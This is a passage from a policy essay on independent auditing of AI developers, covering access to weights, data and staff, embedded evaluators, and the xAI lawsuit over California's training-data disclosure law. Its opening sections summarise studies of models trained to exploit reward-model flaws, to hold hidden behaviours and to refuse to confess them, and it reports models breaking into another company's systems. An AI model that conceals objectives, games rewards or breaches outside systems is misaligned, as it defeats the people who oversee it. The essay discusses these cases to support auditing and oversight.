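Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much access helps assessors in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue an objective without disclosing it, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. The teams didn't know the objective or how the model had been trained.

The researchers had invented 52 flaws in the reward models that score AI answers during training. One was that reward models give high scores to recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate doesn't belong. The researchers taught the model about the flaws through synthetic documents, then trained it to exploit some of them. It also exploited others that it knew only from the documents. Its hidden objective was to do whatever it believed the reward models would score highly, whether or not users wanted it. Finally, the researchers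 trained it not to reveal this objective.

The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all found the objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. The successful teams used different methods, including a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into parts people can interpret. But the training data was important to all of them because it contained the documents about the flaws. Once a team had found those documents, it could test whether the model acted on them.

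This is good evidence that querying alone can fail, but only one team tried it. The experiment can't separate the effect of the data from that of the weights, because every team that had one also had the other. Marks and colleagues later tried individual techniques themselves, although they already knew what they were looking for. In one, they had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. This can bring out things the model conceals as an assistant, and it needs neither weights nor data.

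The set-up may also have made the data look more useful than it usually is. The documents described the flaws in plain English, so a search could find them. If a model had become flattering because of a reward based on user ratings, as GPT-4o apparently did, there might be no such document, and the assessor would need the reward code.

### What access to the weights adds

A larger test gives evidence about access to the weights. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. An AI agent running on Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model with different tools, but never with the training data. It could make ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right.

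With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. White-box tools helped with some models, and on the group of models where they worked best, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. One white-box tool, which alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest, lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%. The best tools were black-box ones that used a second model to write many varied prompts. The most successful tool, which had the model continue raw text outside the chat format, reached 58.0%.

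Access to the weights added less in this test than a better way of asking questions. Part of the reason was the agent, which Sheshadri and colleagues found sometimes barely used a tool, or got useful evidence from one but failed to draw the right conclusion. A skilled person or a newer model might do better with the same access. The best "black-box" tools also needed more access than a company's public chatbot normally gives, since they relied on having the model continue raw text or on writing the start of its reply.

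The results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained each model. Some models learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and others from example conversations. The researchers also trained models not to confess, using either a milder or a stricter method. With document-trained models, the raw-text tool succeeded on 86.6% of attempts after the milder secrecy training and 82.6% after the stricter kind. With conversation-trained models, the tool's benefit was modest, and it largely disappeared after the stricter training.

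An assessor who finds nothing wrong with a model needs to know how its developer trained it. If the developer used example conversations and penalised the model for admitting to certain things, finding nothing wrong is much weaker evidence that the model has no problems. One paragraph about this training in a public report could change how much weight an audit deserves.

### From a public report to internal records

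Stephen Casper and colleagues made an early case for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). They argued that auditors with access to a model's weights can run stronger attacks, examine the model's internal activity and fine-tune it to bring out hidden abilities. They also argued for "outside-the-box" access to documentation, code, data and internal test results. A company can allow this without handing over its weights, by letting auditors work on its premises or through a specially designed interface.

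| Access | What an assessor can do | What they still can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Public report alone | Compare developers, spot vague answers and plan tests | Whether the report is true |
| Report and black-box access | Test claims about the model's behaviour | What caused the behaviour |
| Report and white-box access | Look for hidden knowledge, and fine-tune the model to see whether a refused skill is still there | Which data and methods the developer tried and rejected, and why |
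| Unredacted documents and staff | Compare the report with internal records and ask about decisions | What nobody recorded or noticed |

The kinds of access don't replace one another. An assessor who has the weights but no documents may find that a model can answer many questions about viruses, but not learn whether the developer tried to filter virus material out of the training data. An assessor with only the documents may read that the filter worked but can't test that claim.

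### When the private report differs from the public one

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had access to unpublished material for an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report. It read a draft of an internal review and five passages that the company had removed from the public version, and it received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

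In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report stating that AI had sped up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under 2 but acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

The factor of 2 mattered because Anthropic used it as an early warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models in July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the warning threshold. A reader of only the public version would have had little reason to suspect this. The public statement wasn't exactly false, but it left out how close the estimate was to the threshold, which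 METR could discover only by reading the original.

METR then faced a similar restriction. Its study of the speed-up, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), gives its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table describing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

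A committee of British MPs asked Anthropic about these redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, declined to provide the unredacted report because the information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," White wrote. No third party can check METR's word, but having it in addition to Anthropic's is worth something, since METR has less reason to play down a risk.

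### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems well before the end of development, so testing the final version could not have prevented it. Risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model, and nobody can learn that by testing the model.

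An embedded evaluator works inside the company instead. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting such evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access" soon afterwards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that they would be able to watch models develop during training, follow decisions about how the company builds them and talk directly to staff. This access would nearly solve the problem of omissions, because an evaluator who sits with the training team doesn't have to guess what to ask for.

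Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require them to redact sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents the arrangement partly as an alternative to publishing information the company considers too commercially sensitive to share with everyone, such as compute and training information.

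Payment is a weak point in independent assessment. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture, the consulting firm it hired as another evaluator, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture also each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. An evaluator with that much at stake might hesitate to publish something that would end the relationship.

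OpenAI's programme is narrower than Altman's promise. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms differ:

- Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. One of their questions, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), is whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their developer's controls. They can examine selected checkpoints, training data and records of changes to the training.
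- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal activity of models, will mainly advise OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

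Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about it. The unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. In return, Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions.

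Access to staff is also limited. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that no standards for this kind of work exist yet.

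Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo verifies it independently. The rule has a reasonable purpose, since one employee's impression may be mistaken, but it could also keep an inconvenient remark out of the report for as long as OpenAI declines to confirm it. Apollo may at least disclose that OpenAI declined, so readers would know that something was missing. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme as a voluntary step with credible partners but notes that it falls short of what Altman pledged, which seems right. The planned follow-up with Transluce in early 2027 will show whether OpenAI means to go further.

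### Access that others can withdraw

An evaluator with no legal right to access a model can lose that access at short notice. Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic withheld the model from the UK's AI Security Institute in September 2026, the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

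The decision may not have been entirely Anthropic's. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their newest models with the institute until American officials had tested them. The models were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A senior US official described this as the policy for every new frontier model. If so, one government can shut out another's institute, even if that institute is well funded and has a good relationship with the companies.

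The EU's AI Office is in a stronger position because Article 92 of the AI Act lets it evaluate a model itself. It can do so when the documents it has requested are not enough to judge compliance, or when it is investigating a systemic risk. It can ask for access through an interface or other technical means, including the source code. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed going further and placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies.

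In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would give licensed verifiers the right to see unredacted records at any time. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Representative Trahan's office, a verifier who judged a catastrophe imminent would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. An evaluator whose access depends on a company's invitation has no such duty and may have agreed to let the company read the findings first.

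### What a public report adds for each assessor

A public report can help even a regulator that has the power to demand documents. The Code of Practice allows the AI Office to make only narrow requests, and a published fact can help it justify one. For example, if a developer has published that it rewarded a model for short reasoning, the office can ask for the results of that decision.

An auditor can compare the claims in a public report with the company's internal records. Publishing a claim also gives the company more to lose if an auditor finds it false. If an auditor finds test questions in the training data, the finding does more harm to a company that told its customers it had removed them than to one that never mentioned them.

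Invited evaluators are usually short of time. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra before its release, and could have used that time better with a full account of the model's training. Publication also helps evaluators when they write up their findings, because a company can hardly ask them to redact what it has already made public. If Anthropic had published more of the evidence on how fast AI was accelerating its research, METR could have cited it, and the MPs could have judged the conclusion for themselves.

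Uninvited researchers depend most on public reports, because they may have no other information about how a developer trained its model. Yet they have done much of the checking so far. Blankvoort and colleagues graded the EU summaries using only public documents. Redwood Research criticised Anthropic's handling of reasoning text after the company disclosed its error, and Spiesberger and colleagues found the leaked puzzles in Olmo 3 because anyone could search the data. They needed no agreement with the developer, so the developer had no right to choose the researchers, limit their questions or redact their results.

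## Trade secrets, free speech, security and empty compliance

A public report is most useful to outsiders when it is specific, but developers least want to publish specific facts. A rival might copy a method, an attacker might exploit a safety detail, or an author might sue over a named source. xAI has gone to court to argue that California can't demand even a summary. Other critics worry that companies will publish their reports and nothing will change.

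### xAI's three claims

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and has since merged with SpaceX, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. Three days later AB 2013 took effect, the law that requires a summary of training data on twelve topics. The company claimed that it violated three amendments to the US Constitution.

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property without compensation, and the Supreme Court has accepted that a trade secret can be property. In its complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI called its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public".

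This argument has some force. Finding good training data takes money and many failed trials, and a secret is worth little once it is posted on a website. AB 2013 also covers models released since the start of 2022, more than two years before California passed it. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that a court would ask whether the company could reasonably expect confidentiality when it developed the information. A company that chose its data in 2023 had no such law to plan for.

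xAI argued that California was violating the First Amendment by forcing it to speak about how it builds Grok. It also argued that AB 2013 was too vague under the Fourteenth Amendment, which requires laws to be clear enough to follow. The law doesn't define "dataset" or "data point", and its list of topics is open-ended, so a company can't be sure when it has disclosed enough.

The day after suing, xAI posted a short summary that it said gave away no secrets, but it argued that the law required more. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* quotes xAI's complaint that the law "hands competitors a roadmap".

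### Why the judge left the law in force

In January 2026 xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would suspend the law while the case continued. To get one, it had to show that it was likely to win. Judge Jesus Bernal denied the request on 4 March.

California had argued that xAI lacked standing to sue, meaning that it had no real injury to complain about. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), Judge Bernal disagreed because the state had never ruled out enforcing the law against the company.

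Bernal found the trade-secret claim too abstract. xAI acknowledged that many AI companies use overlapping datasets but argued that the differences matter. It had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. He accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, so xAI can try again with more detail.

The free-speech claim depends mostly on which test the courts apply:

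| Test | What it applies to | What the state has to show | Who favours it here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that compel people to say particular things | A compelling interest, and a law tightly fitted to it | xAI |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Commercial speech, such as information about a product | A substantial interest, directly advanced by a law no broader than necessary | Judge Bernal |
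| The *Zauderer* test | Factual, uncontroversial commercial disclosures | A reasonable link to a substantial interest, without undue burden | California and its supporters |

Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because people can use them to choose between AI products. He didn't believe xAI's argument that consumers could learn nothing useful from them. But he had little evidence on whether California could inform consumers with a narrower law, and he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this claim, though an injunction requires more than a possibility.

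The vagueness claim failed partly because xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without difficulty. Bernal did not decide whether a company that builds another developer's model into its product has to describe the data used to train that model, and xAI hadn't said that it did this.

### The appeal

xAI took the case to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, quotes its description of Bernal's ruling as "flawed from top to bottom". The company argues that commercial speech covers only speech that proposes a sale, which a page about training data does not. It also relies on *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a 2024 case in which the Ninth Circuit ruled against a California law that made social media companies explain how they moderate controversial content. In its reply brief,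 it adds that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what data to collect.

California answers that facts which help people choose a product are "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The state also points out that xAI still hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

A brief from the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) and 28 other scholars and groups compares the summary to an ingredient label. The law can make a food company disclose saturated fat even if the company would rather not. The brief says the social media case is different because those companies would have had to reveal their opinions on contested political subjects. It also notes that xAI's own lawyers compared training data to ingredients when arguing about trade secrets.

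The comparison with food supports both sides, because a label lists the ingredients without giving the recipe. Naming Common Crawl is like listing flour, while disclosing the exact share of each topic and the settings of each filter is closer to giving the recipe. AB 2013 mostly requires developers to disclose ingredients, but its requirement to describe how they cleaned the data could extend to the recipe, depending on how much detail California expects.

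Two other briefs make broader arguments for the law. The Knight Institute, which defends free speech, favours a relaxed legal test for laws that help accurate information about products to circulate, according to the summary on its page *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). The Center for AI and Digital Policy, another association and several AI researchers argue that nobody can meaningfully assess a model without basic facts about its data, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). That claim is a little too strong, since evaluators learn a good deal by testing models whose data they know nothing about, though such tests rarely show why a model behaves as it does.

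The court heard the case on 18 November 2026. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. The law remains in force, and Bernal has paused his part of the case until the appeal ends.

California's best defence is that the law requires very little. Sokhansanj similarly argues that the trade-secret claim becomes much weaker if the state accepts the general summaries that OpenAI and Anthropic have posted. But if California wins by accepting summaries that reveal almost nothing, assessors will gain little.

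### What a ruling on climate reports suggests

Nine days before the hearing, a Ninth Circuit panel decided a similar dispute over two California climate laws. SB 253 makes companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue report greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 makes those with more than $500 million report the financial risks they face from climate change. Business groups had argued that both laws compel speech.

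The panel split the laws by the kind of information they require. For a supermarket chain, SB 253 covers fuel burned in its own lorries, electricity it buys, and emissions from the farms and factories that supply it. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the judges treated fuel and electricity use as facts about the company's own operations, so they applied intermediate scrutiny and let those reports go ahead. Supplier emissions concern other people's conduct, so the panel applied strict scrutiny and found this requirement probably fails.

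SB 261 probably fails too. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the judges objected to making companies predict future laws and reputational harm, and express value judgements on a contested political subject. Stempel's *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (2026) calls the decision a partial victory for the business groups.

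AB 2013 mostly resembles the part that survived. It requires developers to disclose facts about their own past conduct, such as whether they licensed their data and when they collected it. A law requiring them to disclose how a data supplier treated its workers would be easier to challenge, because it would concern another company's conduct.

Laws that ask for design decisions and the reasons behind them could also be challenged on free speech grounds. "We gave user ratings a weight of 20%, and tested 50%" is a factual statement, but "We judged that the benefits of release outweighed the loss of monitoring" is a value judgement, which a company could compare to the reports under SB 261. The risk assessments that SB 53 requires also contain predictions. The comparison with SB 261 isn't decisive, because a court might still treat a developer's predictions about its own product as a kind of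 safety warning. But legislators would probably be safer asking for the option chosen, the alternatives tested and the results than asking for a justification.

The climate case also shows how one overambitious requirement can endanger a whole law. A lower court now has to decide whether the rule on suppliers can be separated from the rest of SB 253. If it can't, the court could also block the requirement that companies report their own emissions.

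### What the xAI case won't settle

Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that Bernal didn't declare AB 2013 constitutional. The Ninth Circuit, too, is deciding only whether to suspend the law for now. Neither court has settled whether any particular dataset is a trade secret or how detailed a "high-level summary" must be.

The court's reasoning could matter more than its decision. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains how each test would affect SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. If the court applied strict scrutiny and struck down AB 2013, almost any disclosure law would be at risk. Intermediate scrutiny would still give companies a reasonable basis to sue and perhaps delay new rules. The *Zauderer* test would protect most disclosure laws. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that joined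 the brief for California, thinks xAI will probably lose but that a win would have very large consequences. New York and Illinois are in other federal circuits, so their courts wouldn't have to follow the Ninth Circuit.

### Which facts would help a rival or an attacker

Even if states are allowed to demand reports, some facts about training are dangerous or costly to publish. Suppose a company spends $5 million testing each of ten training methods and only one works. A rival that learns which method worked can skip the other nine and save $45 million. This is a problem for independent assessment, because assessors often need to see the rejected options most.

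Attackers would want different information. An exact list of virology papers removed from the training data would tell someone which papers to paste into a prompt. The exact wording of an instruction that permitted cheating during training might help a user bring the cheating back. Many other facts would help neither group:

| Fact about training | Value to a rival | Value to an attacker | Sensible way to report it |
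|---|---|---|---|
| Main data sources | Usually small, but larger for a rare source | Very small | Publish |
| Exact data mixture | Large | Very small | Publish ranges and give a regulator the figures |
| Results of rejected methods | Large | Usually small | Give to a regulator and publish later |
| Overlap with tests, and counts of refusals | Very small | Very small | Publish |
| Whether graders saw the reasoning text | Small | Small | Publish |
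| List of dangerous documents removed | Small | Possibly large | Publish the amount removed and test results, but not the list |

Redaction works best for a few sensitive details in an otherwise public document. If the developer has to state its reasons, readers at least know what kind of information is missing. But unless an official can see the original, the developer alone decides whether its redactions are justified.

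Delayed publication suits methods that lose their commercial value quickly, but models also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026 and its successor in November. With a one-year delay, the report on Astra would have appeared about ten months after the successor. The report would still help researchers studying how training affects behaviour, but not a hospital deciding whether to use the model.

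Aggregate figures often give assessors enough information. If a developer stated that 20% to 30% of its training tokens were computer code, an assessor could expect the model to have had practice with programming, but a rival would not learn the precise mixture. The categories have to be narrow enough to be informative, because "data from partners" could cover a newspaper archive, medical records or a set of graded conversations.

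If developers disclose everything to a regulator and the public sees only a summary, the most sensitive facts stay protected and someone can still check them. For example, OpenAI would not tell Redwood Research the scale of its reinforcement learning, but a regulator could have read the figure in confidence and published its conclusion about the grading error. The public would then depend on the regulator's skill and staffing, and the regulator's files would attract thieves.

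The evidence supports protecting particular facts more than it supports keeping training secret in general. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that graders saw reasoning text by mistake, with no obvious benefit to their rivals. The openness of Olmo 3 and Apertus is weaker evidence because those models are much less capable.

### Why naming a source can be expensive

A vague report can also protect a developer from copyright claims. In the United States, an owner of a registered work who proves infringement can usually claim at least $750 in statutory damages without showing any loss. If a developer's report led to successful claims over 100,000 books, the minimum would be $75 million. The penalty for an inadequate report could be much lower. AB 2013 has no penalty of its own and would probably be enforced through California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows up to $2,500 per violation.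 A court could count one inadequate report as many violations, but a lawyer might still advise a company to name as little of its training data as possible.

Meta's Llama models are the best evidence that this happens. Meta's 2023 paper on the first LLaMA model named Books3, a collection that contained pirated books, as a source. Authors who sued Meta that July cited the paper in their complaint. The paper on Llama 2, published later the same month, mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. The timing alone proves little, since Meta had probably written most of the second paper before the lawsuit. But internal emails from the case show a Meta manager listing measures to reduce the company's legal exposure from using LibGen, a pirate library, including not disclosing that it had used LibGen.

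Litigation doesn't guarantee a full answer either. In another case, Meta named only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training data. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that the judge doubted the list was complete.

Vague reports don't protect companies from lawsuits. xAI's California summary names only broad categories of data, yet two publishers and a group of authors have filed three copyright suits against the companies behind Grok over the use of books in AI training, according to Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books*. The lack of detail may still make such claims harder to prove.

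Legislators could reduce the risk by barring plaintiffs from using a report as evidence. But the EU designed its training-content summary partly to help copyright holders enforce their rights, so barring its use as evidence would defeat one of its main purposes. Such a bar would make more sense for reports on rewards or testing, which have little to do with copyright. For data sources, a higher penalty for omissions would do more to discourage developers from leaving sources out.

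### Reports that nobody enforces or uses

Shen and colleagues' 2026 paper on data transparency describes two ways a disclosure law can fail even when it asks for the right information. An "enforcement gap" arises when no one makes companies do everything the law requires. An "impact gap" arises when the published information doesn't change what developers do or what the public understands.

When Sokhansanj wrote in January, California's attorney general had issued no guidance on how detailed a summary must be and had taken no action against anyone. According to Popular AI, the state's Justice Department has requested money to monitor and enforce the law. The money would help, but officials will still find it hard to prove that a vague answer breaks a law that asks for a "high-level summary", and even harder to discover a source the developer left out.

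A second mandate can help outsiders look for problems. In its California disclosure, OpenAI says it began collecting data around 2018, but its EU summary for GPT-6 Astra lists a collection period starting in 2013. A reader with both documents can ask OpenAI who collected the earlier data.

Shen and colleagues illustrate the impact gap by comparing AI disclosures to nutrition labels. Publishing the numbers on a cereal box doesn't ensure that shoppers read them, understand them or buy something healthier. Supporters of AB 2013 also cite food labels, to argue that the law is ordinary and constitutional, but a label can be lawful and still have little effect.

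Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider take this argument furthest in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011). They argue that people face far too many disclosures to read, often lack the knowledge to interpret them, and may not want to make every decision themselves. Lawmakers keep adding disclosure requirements because they look cheap and offend few people. A user who never opens a chatbot's terms of service is also unlikely to read a disclosure covering twelve topics about its training data.

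Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil are more hopeful in *Full Disclosure* (2007). They found that disclosure works when people get information when they need it, in a form they can use, and companies respond to what people do with it. Los Angeles, for example, requires restaurants to display a hygiene grade. Diners who see a C in the window can eat elsewhere, which gives the owner a reason to clean the kitchen.

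Nothing comparable happens when a developer posts a general description of its data on a help page. But ordinary users can benefit from a report without reading it. A company that buys AI services might refuse to consider a model without figures on train-test overlap, and a journalist might rank developers by how much they disclose. This answers Ben-Shahar and Schneider's objection only if such readers exist and somebody acts on what they find.

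Emissions reporting provides measured evidence that disclosure can change how companies behave. WilmerHale notes that the Ninth Circuit credited studies in which emissions fell by about 7% to 8% when companies had to report their own emissions and purchased energy. Sorabh Tomar's *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (2023) found that emissions from American facilities fell by 7.9%. His evidence suggests that companies compared themselves with competitors using the reported figures and then made cuts, so the reports had an effect without shoppers having to read them.

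The same thing is less likely to happen with current AI summaries. Emissions reports use a common unit, so a manager can see that a competitor's factory pollutes half as much. Nobody can compare "diverse datasets" with "broad partnerships" that way. A few standard numbers would make comparison possible, such as the share of test questions found in the training data or the share of training episodes in which graders saw the reasoning text. Even then, a reported number might fall because companies had found a more flattering way to count, so someone would have to check the method.

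### A federal standard in place of state laws

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, that proposed replacing state disclosure rules with a federal standard. It told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state AI laws, including any that compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would then consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. The order also created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court.

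There is a good case for one national standard, because developers could write one report instead of several and assessors could compare answers to the same questions. But a weak federal rule could replace stronger state ones. If it required only a model's name, release date and intended uses, reports would be consistent across the country but wouldn't show how developers trained their models.

States have resisted. Shortly before the order, 36 state attorneys general urged Congress not to block state AI laws. New York and Illinois have since adopted their frontier laws, and California is still defending AB 2013. States have a strong legal argument, because a president can't override a state law by order. That takes Congress or an agency acting within powers Congress gave it. The FCC regulates communications by wire, radio, satellite and cable, which probably doesn't include how a company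 trains a model.

xAI sued Colorado over its AI law on 9 April 2026, according to an editor's note in Simpson's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is also challenging that law. But AB 2013 was still in force at the end of November, and no federal standard had replaced it. A federal standard is now more likely to come from Congress, where the FRONTIER Act would override state rules on catastrophic-risk reporting.

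A victory for xAI could also make a federal standard harder to write, because the First Amendment limits Congress and the FCC just as it limits California. If the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a requirement to publish a summary of training data, companies could use the same argument against a national reporting requirement.
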